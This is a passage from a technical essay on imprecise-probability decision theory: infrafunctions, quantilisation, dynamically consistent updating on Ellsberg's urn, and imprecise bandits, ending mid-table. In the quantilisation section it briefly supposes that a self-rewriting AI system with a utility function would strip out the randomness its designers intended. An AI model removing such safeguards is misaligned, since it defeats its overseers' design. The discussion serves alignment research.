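u(x) = 1/2 − (x − 1/3)³(x − 2/3).

This function rises until x = 7/12 and then falls, and the agent satisfies all five axioms. The slope drops to zero at x = 1/3 and then becomes positive again, so u is not concave. But any increasing transformation of u represents the same preferences, and one of those might be concave.

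No concave function represents these preferences. The lotteries 1/3 and 2/3 are equally good, with u = 1/2 at both, but u changes much more slowly near 1/3. Moving up from 1/3 by 0.1 is as much of an improvement as moving down from 2/3 by 0.0067, and moving up from 1/3 by 0.01 matches moving down from 2/3 by only 0.0000087. Suppose a concave function v represented these preferences. A concave function has a finite slope on each side of 2/3, so a short step down from 2/3 raises v by at most a fixed multiple of the step's length. The matching step up from 1/3 raises v by the same amount, but the ratio of its length to that of the step from 2/3 grows without limit as the steps shrink. So the right-hand slope of v at 1/3 is zero. A concave function can't rise after its slope reaches zero, so v would be no higher at 7/12 than at 1/3, which contradicts the fact that 7/12 is better.

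Adding one more axiom restores concavity. The axiom is that mixing a best lottery T into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. Fabio Maccheroni used this condition in *Maxmin under Risk* (2002), with T a sure outcome. Garrabrant's agent violates it. The agent's best lottery is 7/12, and it is indifferent between 1/3 and 2/3. Mixing each equally with 7/12 gives about 0.458, where u is 0.5004, and 0.625, where u is 0.5010, so the agent now prefers the second.

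To see why the extra axiom works, let s(L) be the number for which L is as good as a lottery that gives W with probability s(L) and T otherwise. A5 and the new axiom ensure that there is only one such number (unless all lotteries are equally good), and that it is smaller for better lotteries. Blending L with T, with weight k on L, multiplies s by k. Suppose s(L) = 0.8 and s(M) = 0.2. Blending L with T, with weight 1/4 on L, gives a lottery with s = 0.2. By A4, mixing this blend with M, with weight 0.8 on the blend, gives a lottery with s at most 0.2. That lottery contains L and M with weight 0.2 each and T with weight 0.6. It is therefore the even mixture of L and M, blended with T with weight 0.4 on the mixture, so s for the even mixture is at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. The same steps work for other numbers and weights, so −s is a concave utility function.

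If T must be a sure outcome, the axiom excludes agents that prefer some lottery to every sure outcome, which are the agents Garrabrant wanted to include. The argument works equally well if T is a lottery.

### Making mixtures strictly better

A1 to A5 still allow ties. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies all five, and so does an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries. To remove ties from convex menus, we need a strict version of the preference for mixing: if L and M are different but equally good, every mixture that gives both positive weight is better than either.

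With this axiom, a convex menu can't have two best lotteries. They would be equally good, so their even mixture would be on the menu and better than both. If the menu is also compact and the agent satisfies A1 to A4, it has exactly one best lottery. Eisenstat's argument that a best lottery exists still applies, because it uses only the compactness and convexity of the set of available lotteries. A menu without mixtures can still have more than one best lottery.

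The strict axiom also makes A4 and A5 unnecessary. To prove A4, suppose that L ≻ M but some mixture N of the two is worse than M. By A3, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. N lies between that mixture and M, which are equally good, so by the strict axiom N is better than M, a contradiction. To prove A5, suppose that L ≻ M but some mixture N of the two is exactly as good as M. By the strict axiom, the lottery halfway between N and M is better than M. N is a mixture of this lottery and L, both of which are better than M, so by A4 N is better than M, again a contradiction.

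Garrabrant's counterexample satisfies the strict axiom because any two equally good lotteries are on opposite sides of the peak at 7/12. A unique choice therefore doesn't require a concave utility function. Concavity doesn't guarantee a unique choice either, since expected utility is concave and allows ties.

An agent of this kind can choose the corner of the curved menu of lotteries, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), without giving up continuity, by ranking lotteries by how close they are to the corner. A mixture of two lotteries at equal distance from the corner is closer to it than either of them, so the strict axiom holds and the corner is the only best lottery. The same construction can single out any lottery on any menu, even one in the interior. Infradistributions can single out only Pareto optima, because yielding more utility never lowers an act's value. The strict axiom has no such requirement,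 so an agent that ranks lotteries by distance from the corner may turn down a swap that moves probability to an outcome it prefers.

### Infrafunctions

In the council's rule, a lottery's score was its lowest expected utility under v₁ or v₂. Appel calls this kind of score an infrafunction. It is a concave function on lotteries that may jump, but its value at a limit of lotteries is never below the limit of their values. *Infrafunctions Proofs* proves that infrafunctions correspond one to one with closed convex sets of utility functions, where a lottery's score is its lowest expected utility over the set. A set that contains a utility function must also contain every function that is at least as high for each outcome. An infradistribution has the same structure, with measures in place of utility functions and acts in place of lotteries.

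The proof follows the one for infradistributions. Each plane on or above the graph of the score gives a utility function whose value at each sure outcome is the plane's height there.

Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, prove the same correspondence and show that "lowest" has to mean an infimum, which the expected values may approach without reaching. One of their examples is entropy, which is −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) for a lottery that gives the first of two outcomes with probability x. This is the lowest expected value among the utility functions that assign −log t to the first outcome and −log(1−t) to the second, for t strictly between 0 and 1. When x is strictly between 0 and 1, t = x gives the minimum. At x = 1 the entropy is 0, and the expected value −log t approaches 0 as t approaches 1 but never reaches it, because t = 1 is excluded, as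 it would give the second outcome infinite utility. They also construct a continuous preference over lotteries with three outcomes that is a counterexample to Maccheroni's 2002 theorem, which states the worst case as a minimum.

A version of the worst-case description applies even when no concave utility function exists. Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem covers agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and who never find a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than either. Each utility function v gives a lottery an expected value, which an increasing curve then converts to another number. The curve can differ for each v. The lottery's value is the lowest of the converted numbers. Garrabrant's agent meets these conditions, so we can describe it as cautious about its utility function even though it has no infrafunction.

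### Randomising on purpose

An agent has no positive reason to randomise when it evaluates actions by a single utility function. Appel's Proposition 1 states that, for a bounded utility function on a compact set of actions, a distribution over actions has the highest expected utility exactly when it assigns all its probability to actions with the highest utility. The same holds for acts under a single prior.

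This is a problem for some AI alignment proposals that rely on randomising. For example, a designer might want a system to imitate the spread of actions a person would take, including some that score badly. If the system has a utility function and can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove the randomness. With an infrafunction, a random choice can be strictly better than any single action.

Quantilisation is one such proposal. The system takes a reference distribution over actions, such as an estimate of what a person would do, and samples from it after restricting it to, say, the top 1% of actions by utility. Jessica Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that this is the best policy for an agent that thinks its utility function is wrong by a small amount on average under the reference distribution. Appel's Lp-ball theorem extends the result to other ways of measuring the error.

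Let uᵢ be the utility the agent assigns to action i, and let rᵢ be the action's probability under the reference distribution, which is positive for every action. The agent thinks the true utilities vᵢ could be any numbers for which

(∑ rᵢ|vᵢ − uᵢ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Here p is an exponent of at least 1, not a probability, and ε limits the size of the error. The theorem gives the lowest expected utility of a lottery L over all these possibilities:

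∑ Lᵢuᵢ − ε(∑ rᵢ(Lᵢ/rᵢ)^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality to bound how far errors of a given size can lower the expected utility of L, then constructs errors that reach the bound. The penalty is smallest when L is the reference distribution itself, where it equals ε.

When p = 1, the penalty is ε times the largest ratio Lᵢ/rᵢ. The agent knows only that the average error is small, so the whole error could be on one action, and making any action much more likely than under the reference distribution is risky. When p is infinite, no single utility can be wrong by more than ε. The worst case then lowers every lottery's expected utility by the same ε, so the agent maximises expected utility under u.

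The theorem also describes the best lottery when every distribution over the actions is available. It gives action i a probability proportional to rᵢ·max(uᵢ − b, 0)^(p−1) for some cut-off b. As p approaches 1, this becomes the reference distribution restricted to actions above the cut-off, which is quantilisation. When p = 2, the probability of an action above the cut-off is also proportional to how far its utility exceeds the cut-off. *Infrafunctions Proofs* describes this part of the theorem as having only "a physics level of rigor", but we can check small cases directly.

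### Three actions

Suppose three actions have utilities 3, 3 and 0, and the reference distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent among the first two actions and all their mixtures. The table shows the effect of the penalties.

| ε | Best lotteries, p = 2 | Best lotteries, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every mixture of the first two actions | every mixture of the first two actions |
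| 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | every mixture of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.46, 0.08) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Let c be the probability of the third action. For any c, splitting the rest evenly between the first two keeps the penalty lowest. With p = 2, the score is then

3(1 − c) − ε√3·√((1 − c)²/2 + c²).

Raising c slightly from 0 lowers expected utility by 3 units and reduces the penalty by ε√6/2 for each unit of probability added, so it is worthwhile only if ε is above √6, or about 2.45. Below that threshold, (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the only best lottery, and above it the probability of the third action grows gradually with ε.

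With p = 1, the penalty is 3ε times the largest probability in the lottery. As long as c is at most 1/3, the score is (1 − c)(3 − 1.5ε). The agent therefore sets c to 0 when ε is below 2 and to 1/3 when ε is above 2. At ε = 2 the score is 0 for every c in this range, so a segment of lotteries ties for best. Each of these lotteries is a form of quantilisation with a different cut-off. For instance, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) corresponds to sampling from the top five sixths of the reference distribution.

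If 1 < p < ∞ and ε > 0, every compact convex menu has exactly one best lottery. The penalty on a mixture is then less than the average of the penalties on the lotteries being mixed, unless their lists of ratios Lᵢ/rᵢ are proportional. Two different lotteries never have proportional lists, because the probabilities in each add up to 1, so the strict axiom holds.

The penalty also makes the choice less sensitive to small changes in utility. If we lower the second action's utility from 3 to 2.9, an expected utility maximiser takes the first action with certainty. With p = 2 and ε = 1, the penalised agent moves only from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to about (0.52, 0.48, 0).

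### A guarantee or a compromise

Appel and Kosoy use concave scores because these scores guarantee a minimum expected utility if the true utility function is in the agent's set. In the three-action example with p = 1 and ε = 1, the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0) then has a true expected utility of at least 1.5. Taking the first action for certain guarantees only 0, because the agent's estimate of 3 could be too high by 3 for that action and exactly right for the others.

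Garrabrant arrived at the same mathematics by thinking about compromise. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are the utility functions of two people instead of two guesses by one council. If a person's utility is concave and the alternative is worth 0, then an even chance of getting what they want is worth at least half as much as getting it for certain. This lets people settle disputes by lottery. We can combine the two people's preferences by scoring each lottery with the geometric mean of their expected utilities. For the wetland and the forest, this is √(q(1−q)), which is highest at q = 1/2. Maximising the geometric mean gives the Nash bargaining solution, but the score also ranks all the other lotteries. The score is also concave, and we can combine it with other people's scores in the same way.

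The geometric mean is an infrafunction, so it must also be a worst case over some set of utility functions. For two people, the set consists of all weighted sums of v₁ and v₂ whose weights are positive and multiply to 1/4. For any such weights w₁ and w₂, the sum w₁a + w₂b is never less than √(ab), and if a and b are positive, some pair of weights gives exactly √(ab).

The two approaches can still lead to different choices. On the triangle from the bargaining example, with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the geometric mean is highest at (2, 1), while the smaller of the two utilities is highest at about (1.33, 1.33). A council that is unsure which utility function is right has a reason to prefer the second point, which guarantees at least 1.33 under either one. Two people who are each sure of their own values may reasonably settle on (2, 1).

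A reader of Appel's proposal objected that an agent's restraint shouldn't depend on having a source of randomness. The three-action example supports this objection. Since the reference distribution is uniform, every action taken with certainty has the same penalty. An agent that can't randomise therefore chooses as it would if it trusted u completely, however large ε is. A less even reference distribution would steer it towards common actions, but quantilisation protects against an error on one action by spreading the choice over many. The reader was also wary of relying on the worst case, because good results depend on a suitable set of utility functions. When p is infinite, for example, the agent allows for errors but they never affect its choice.

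The agent also has to act on the result of its random choice. Suppose again that p = 1 and ε = 1, and a coin toss selects the first action. If the agent then re-evaluates its options, that action scores 0 and another toss scores 1.5, so it keeps tossing and never acts. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping independence does not lead to irrationality or make an agent exploitable. As in Raiffa's example, that is plausible only for an agent that keeps to its original plan, because an agent that kept re-evaluating would pay for a new toss every time.

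## The urn with partial information: updating and learning

Keeping to a plan is harder when new information arrives partway through. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize of utility 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black for the same prize.

The plan to bet on black is the earlier bet on "black or yellow", (0, 1, 1), and the plan to bet on red is the bet on "red or yellow", (1, 0, 1). Their lower expectations are 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, so before the news the agent plans to bet on black.

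Now the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. If q is the prior probability of black, the new probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + q), and the new probability of black is q/(1/3 + q). As q rises from 0 to 2/3, the new probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and that of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

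The agent could have predicted this switch before the draw. It happens because updating each distribution separately discards the hedge between black and yellow. The updated set still allows for an urn with no black balls, but it no longer accounts for the 2/3 chance of winning on yellow in that urn.

### Keeping the value of the other branch

For each q, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the weights of 1/3 on red and q on black without rescaling them to sum to 1. It preserves the hedge by adding a constant of 2/3 − q, the amount the agent expected to earn on yellow. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), or 1 − q, with a minimum of 1/3 at q = 2/3. A bet on black is worth q + (2/3 − q), which is 2/3 for every q. These are the values the two plans had before the news, so the agent still bets on black.

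In general, let E be the event that the agent observes, and let g be what it would have received in the states outside E. Write h(f; g) for the value of the act that yields f on E and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is

[h(f; g) − h(0; g)] / [h(1; g) − h(0; g)].

In terms of the pairs (m, b) that make up an infradistribution, the update restricts m to E and adds to b the expected value of g under the part of m outside E. The subtraction and division normalise the result without changing the ranking, so the agent ranks its remaining options exactly as it ranked the corresponding whole plans. This property is dynamic consistency. (If the denominator is zero, nothing the agent does after E affects the worst case, and the rule gives no ranking.)

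With a single prior, the terms involving g cancel and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. With several priors, g can affect which prior is the worst case, so the terms don't cancel. An agent that uses this rule therefore has to know what it would have done and received on branches that didn't occur.

In the urn, this dependence is extreme. Suppose the remaining options yield utility x on red and y on black, both between 0 and 1. If yellow would have paid 1, their value is the minimum over q of x/3 + qy + 2/3 − q. Since y is at most 1, the minimum is at q = 2/3, and the updated value is x/3 + 2y/3. The agent then chooses as if it were certain that the urn holds 60 black balls. If yellow would have paid nothing, the minimum of x/3 + qy is at q = 0, and the updated value after normalising is x. The agent then chooses as if there were no black balls, even though it learns the same thing in both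 cases and can no longer win the prize for yellow.

Diffractor and Vanessa introduce the rule with an example where separate updating produces a tie that shouldn't be there. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in.

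Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent also says "tails" on heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" on heads, it expects 1 and 0.25. So the best unrandomised plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected value of at least 0.5. But once the coin has landed heads, separate updating gives both answers a worst case of 0. The constants break this false tie by adding the value of the tails branch, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is then 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads".

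If the agent had planned to say "heads" on tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25. It should then also say "heads" on heads, which guarantees 0.25, while "tails" guarantees nothing. The right answer on one branch therefore depends on the agent's plan for the other, even if that plan is bad.

Separate updating can still lower the agent's guarantee even if the agent has its own trustworthy coin to randomise with. Under the best randomised plan, the agent says "heads" with probability 1/4 after seeing heads, which guarantees 0.625. Separate updating recommends probability 1/2, which guarantees only 0.5.

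### Dominated choices, unwanted news and sunk costs

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that problems of this kind undermine the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They give the details in an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), using an urn like this one with the colours swapped.

First, suppose an agent updates each prior separately and doesn't foresee its own reversal. It can take a bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay 0.01 for a bet that wins on yellow and lets it choose between red and black if it hears that the ball isn't yellow. It pays because it plans to choose black, and that plan is worth 2/3 − 0.01. But if it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red. It therefore ends up with "red or yellow" minus 0.01, which is worse in every state than the free bet.

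An agent that foresees the reversal avoids this loss but has a reason to avoid information. If it can commit to black without learning whether the ball is yellow, its plan is worth 2/3. If it does learn this, it will switch to red, and its plan is worth only 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to find out.

Economists accept that a player may want to commit in advance to influence an opponent, and that a smoker may throw away cigarettes to resist a craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think neither case resembles this one, because the agent is protecting itself only from its own way of representing uncertainty, which it could change on reflection. The behaviour is especially odd in a theory motivated by a lack of reliable information, where one would expect the agent to value information more.

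An agent that keeps to its plan has neither of these problems. It has no reason to refuse free news, because it can always ignore what it hears. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this agent with an example about sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent pays S in advance for a prize of 1 if the ball is yellow. Without the prize, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. With the prize, the best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 2/3 − S. At a price of 0.3, the agent buys the prize, and when it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black. At a price of 0.35, it doesn't buy, and after the same news it bets on red. The remaining bets are the same in both cases, yet the agent's choice depends on money it has already spent or saved.

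This is less damaging than it sounds, because the price affects the later bet only by determining whether the agent holds the yellow prize. An agent given the prize for free would also bet on black. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein can reply that holding the prize shouldn't matter once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, because the prize is then worthless.

The disagreement is about whether the agent, after the news, should evaluate only what can still happen or its whole policy. The infra-Bayesian choice to bet on black looks arbitrary if only what can still happen matters, but it makes sense if the whole policy does. That bet completes the policy with the higher guaranteed chance of winning.

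No maximin agent can meet all of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's requirements. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares a problem in which yellow pays 1 with one in which it pays nothing. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the two problems are identical, so an agent that considers only the remaining outcomes must make the same bet in both. But an agent with Ellsberg's preferences plans to bet on black if yellow pays 1 and on red if it pays nothing. It must therefore give up those preferences, abandon one of the plans, or take account of what yellow would have paid.

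In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that turning down free information results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a rule that ignores excluded branches and works backwards from the end of the problem. Their agents may care when they learn something as well as what they learn.

### Updating only some of the priors

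Hanany and Klibanoff's approach lets the agent keep both Ellsberg's preferences and its plans. The agent applies Bayes' rule to some of the distributions in C and drops the rest. Which ones it keeps can depend on the event, the menu and the act it chose from that menu. After the update, the chosen act must still be at least as good as any other act on the menu that has the same payoffs outside the event.

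The restriction to acts with the same payoffs outside the event is necessary. An agent that divides a budget among bets on several events, then learns which one occurred, will wish it had bet the whole budget on that event, but this doesn't show that its original division was a mistake.

If yellow pays 1 and the agent can randomise, it has to drop every distribution with q below 1/3. Under the rest, the updated probability of black is between 1/2 and 2/3, so black is still a best bet. If yellow pays nothing, the agent drops every distribution with q above 1/3, and red is still a best bet. In this example, the agent could keep only q = 1/3 in both cases, which makes the two bets equally good after the news and seems to avoid making beliefs depend on the plan.

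Hanany and Klibanoff show, by adding a third option, that this doesn't work in general. In this urn, the third option could be a sure payoff of 0.6, available after the agent learns "not yellow". If yellow pays 1, the plan to take the sure payoff has a lower expectation of 0.6. The agent still plans to bet on black, which has a lower expectation of 2/3. If yellow pays nothing, the plan to take the sure payoff has a lower expectation of only 0.2, and the agent still plans to bet on red, which has 1/3. But an agent that kept only q = 1/3 would value each bet at 0.5 after the news and take the 0.6 instead. To follow both plans, an agent would need q to be at least 1/2 in the first case and at most 2/9 in the second, so no single distribution works for both.

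Al-Najjar and Weinstein see this as distorting beliefs to justify a decision already made. They also call it circular, because the agent must find the best plan before it can work out the beliefs that are supposed to guide its choice. A Bayesian can wait for the news and then solve only the part of the problem that remains, which may be much easier when there are many branches.

The infra-Bayesian update is less circular because it uses what the plan yields outside E but not what the plan does after E, so the agent can still work out its best action on E from the updated values. The agent must still plan for the other branches. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) reduce that work with algorithms they describe as easy to implement, but these still need the menu, an act that was optimal before the news, or both. *Updating Ambiguity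 Averse Preferences* extends the approach to variational preferences and several other rules.

### Restricting the set of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different solution in 2003. Their agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule, but only when the set of priors, C, is rectangular. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it, C is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the possible pieces of news from one distribution in C and the conditional probabilities after the news from another.

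The set for the urn fails this test when the news is whether the ball is yellow. With q = 0, "not yellow" has probability 1/3. With q = 2/3, red has probability 1/3 given "not yellow". Multiplying these probabilities gives red a probability of 1/9, but every distribution in C gives it 1/3. The set passes if the news is whether the ball is red, because every distribution in C gives red the same probability.

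We can make the set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. The probability of "not yellow" can then be anything from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red given "not yellow" can independently be anything from 1/3 to 1. This removes the reversal, but the agent now plans to bet on red from the start, which isn't the choice Ellsberg's subjects made. The plan to bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, because the set now includes a distribution under which red is certain, while the plan to bet on red is still worth 1/3. The agent also no longer uses the fact that exactly 30 balls are red, so it values a bet on red alone at 1/9.

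If we leave the set of priors unchanged, Epstein and Schneider's theory doesn't cover this news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should tell an agent what to do with whatever information it has. Restricting the news the theory covers is reasonable when the agent knows in advance what news it will receive and has formed its set of priors one stage at a time. It suits the urn poorly, where the agent knows the overall number of red balls.

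### When plans tie

Ties between plans before the news arrives affect these methods differently. In the sunk-cost example, buying the yellow prize at price S and betting on black is worth 2/3 − S. If the price is exactly 1/3, this plan ties with not buying and betting on red, which is also worth 1/3. But buying the prize and betting on red is worth 0, as is not buying it and betting on black. The agent can therefore choose either of the tied plans, but it has to remember which one it chose when it places its bet.

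Both the infra-Bayesian update and Hanany and Klibanoff's rule enforce this by making the agent's updated preferences depend on its earlier choice. Two agents with the same priors, menu and news may then bet on different colours if they broke an earlier tie differently. Neither makes a mistake, but an observer can infer little from their bets about how likely they think each colour is.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rule can also create ties. When yellow pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes, betting on black was the only best plan before the news. If the agent keeps every distribution with q of at least 1/3, a bet on black and an even mixture of black and red are both worth 1/2 after the news. Picking the mixture would give it the act (1/2, 1/2, 1), whose lower expectation before the news was 1/2 instead of 2/3. The agent can avoid this by dropping a few more distributions, such as those with q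 below 0.4. The infra-Bayesian update never has this problem, because it preserves strict preferences between plans that agree outside the event.

With a rectangular set, ties are mostly harmless. If v is the worst-case value of the agent's remaining options after E, and w is the value of what it gets if E does not occur, the whole plan is worth the minimum of ev + (1 − e)w over the possible probabilities e of E. As long as e is always above 0, any increase in v increases this minimum, so plans that differ only after E tie before the agent learns E exactly when they tie afterwards. The agent can wait until then to break any tie, and can ignore the other branches when it does. If e can be 0, plans may tie beforehand although one is better after E, and waiting lets the agent choose the better one.

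### Learning from many rounds

To learn about its environment, an agent starts with several infradistributions as hypotheses and gives each a prior weight. After observing E, it updates each hypothesis and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by h(1; g) − h(0; g), the denominator of the update rule. If the hypothesis is a single probability distribution, this factor is the probability of E, as in Bayes' rule. In general, it measures how much the worst-case expected utility under that hypothesis can vary with the outcome after E.

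Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to a hypothesis that allows the full interval for q and weight 1/2 to a hypothesis that the urn has no black balls. If yellow would have paid nothing, both multipliers are 1/3, and learning "not yellow" leaves the weights unchanged. If yellow would have paid 1, the multipliers are 1 and 1/3, and the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. So the prize on yellow also affects the agent's confidence in each hypothesis.

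Kosoy's imprecise bandits illustrate what successful learning means in this setting. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms, and each choice yields a reward drawn from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, where an outcome may include more information than the reward. On every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set.

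An agent's regret is how far its expected total reward falls short of some standard. Kosoy's standard is the maximin value, which is the highest lower expectation of any arm. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The maximin value is 0.4 per round, so an agent that always picks arm 2 has no regret, even if the probability is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 on every round. Its regret would be 0.3 per round by the usual standard for adversarial bandits, which is the best single arm in hindsight.

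The agent can be optimistic about which hypothesis is true while staying pessimistic within each hypothesis. It picks the arm with the highest lower expectation under any remaining hypothesis. If its average reward reaches that level, it has no regret, because the true maximin value can't be higher. If its average reward falls clearly short, it can rule out the hypothesis that gave that level. The agent therefore doesn't need to discover each arm's whole credal set, which may be impossible if the adversary never uses some of the distributions.

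Kosoy's algorithm builds on a standard method for ordinary bandits called UCB (upper confidence bound), which is optimistic in this way. With k arms and rewards between −1 and 1, UCB's expected regret over N rounds is at most

8√(kN log N) + 3k.

For two arms, this is about 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 per round over a million. No algorithm can guarantee total regret below √(kN)/10 in every environment. Kosoy proves an upper bound for the new algorithm when the hypotheses loosely resemble those of linear bandits, where an arm is a point in a D-dimensional space and its expected reward is a linear function of that point. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and their worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to D√N, so an agent that also faces an adversary can't have a better general guarantee.

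Near-ties between arms slow learning, but exact ties between the best arms do not. If the best arm's expected reward exceeds that of the next-best level by a gap d, UCB's regret is at most 16k log(N)/d + 3k. With two arms, a gap of 0.4 and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,100, compared with 42,000 for the bound that ignores the gap. In linear bandits, the relevant gap is between the best extreme points and the rest. If the menu of arms is a polytope, the gap is positive (unless all arms are equally good) and regret grows only as the cube of log N. If the menu has a smooth boundary, other extreme points lie arbitrarily close to the best one, so the gap is zero and this faster guarantee doesn't apply.

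### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores only the extreme points it needs to calculate worst cases, so it can update a short list of measures and constants instead of a whole set. This works because the infra-Bayesian update is linear before normalising and therefore never creates new extreme points. Given a single measure, the agent exactly matched a Bayesian agent's results on four ordinary bandit problems.

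One experiment used the two arms whose reward probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7 (arm 1) and between 0.4 and 0.8 (arm 2). The probabilities could change on every round, so past rewards did not help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2. Compared with choosing the better arm each round, its regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always chooses arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one corner of the range of possible probabilities, but as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can use the intervals directly, but it does not show that Bayesian agents have to do worse.

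They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, transparent box behind. In their version, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability α and the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the agent expects

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

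This value rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. The agent found the best policy at each level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no set of probabilities to guard against. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, which an agent with a single prior can also do.

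The "trap bandit" is a better test of learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. Greedy agents chose the arm with the highest expected reward, while others used Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and then acts as if it were true.

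| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Disaster rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
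| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its caution leads to high regret when most worlds are safe. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent avoided the better arm on 99 of 100 pulls.

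With a 1% chance of disaster, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher reward compares 0.7 − 10r with 0.3, where r is its probability that the world is risky. It avoids the higher-reward arm whenever r is above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in the table therefore depends on the Bayesian agent giving risky worlds a probability below 4% when the true figure is 99%. If only 1% of worlds are risky, always pulling the higher-reward arm gives an average regret of 9.6 per run, including disasters, and always avoiding it gives 39.6. The worst-case rule is worth this extra regret only for an agent that has no good reason to think risky worlds are rare.

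Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, and its regret against the best policy still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example with two intervals, this is partly due to the choice of benchmark, since the same agent has no regret against Kosoy's maximin value. The problems have no sequence of states to plan through, so they don't test whether the infra-Bayesian update helps an agent carry out a multi-step plan. Aryal and colleagues leave that for future work.

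## Six bets on one coin: other rules for the same set of probabilities

An agent that can't settle on one probability can judge its options by rules other than worst-case expected utility. These rules use the same set of probabilities but can lead to different choices. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares several of them on a coin whose probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.7. The agent must take one of six bets.

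| Bet | Payoffs on heads and tails | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
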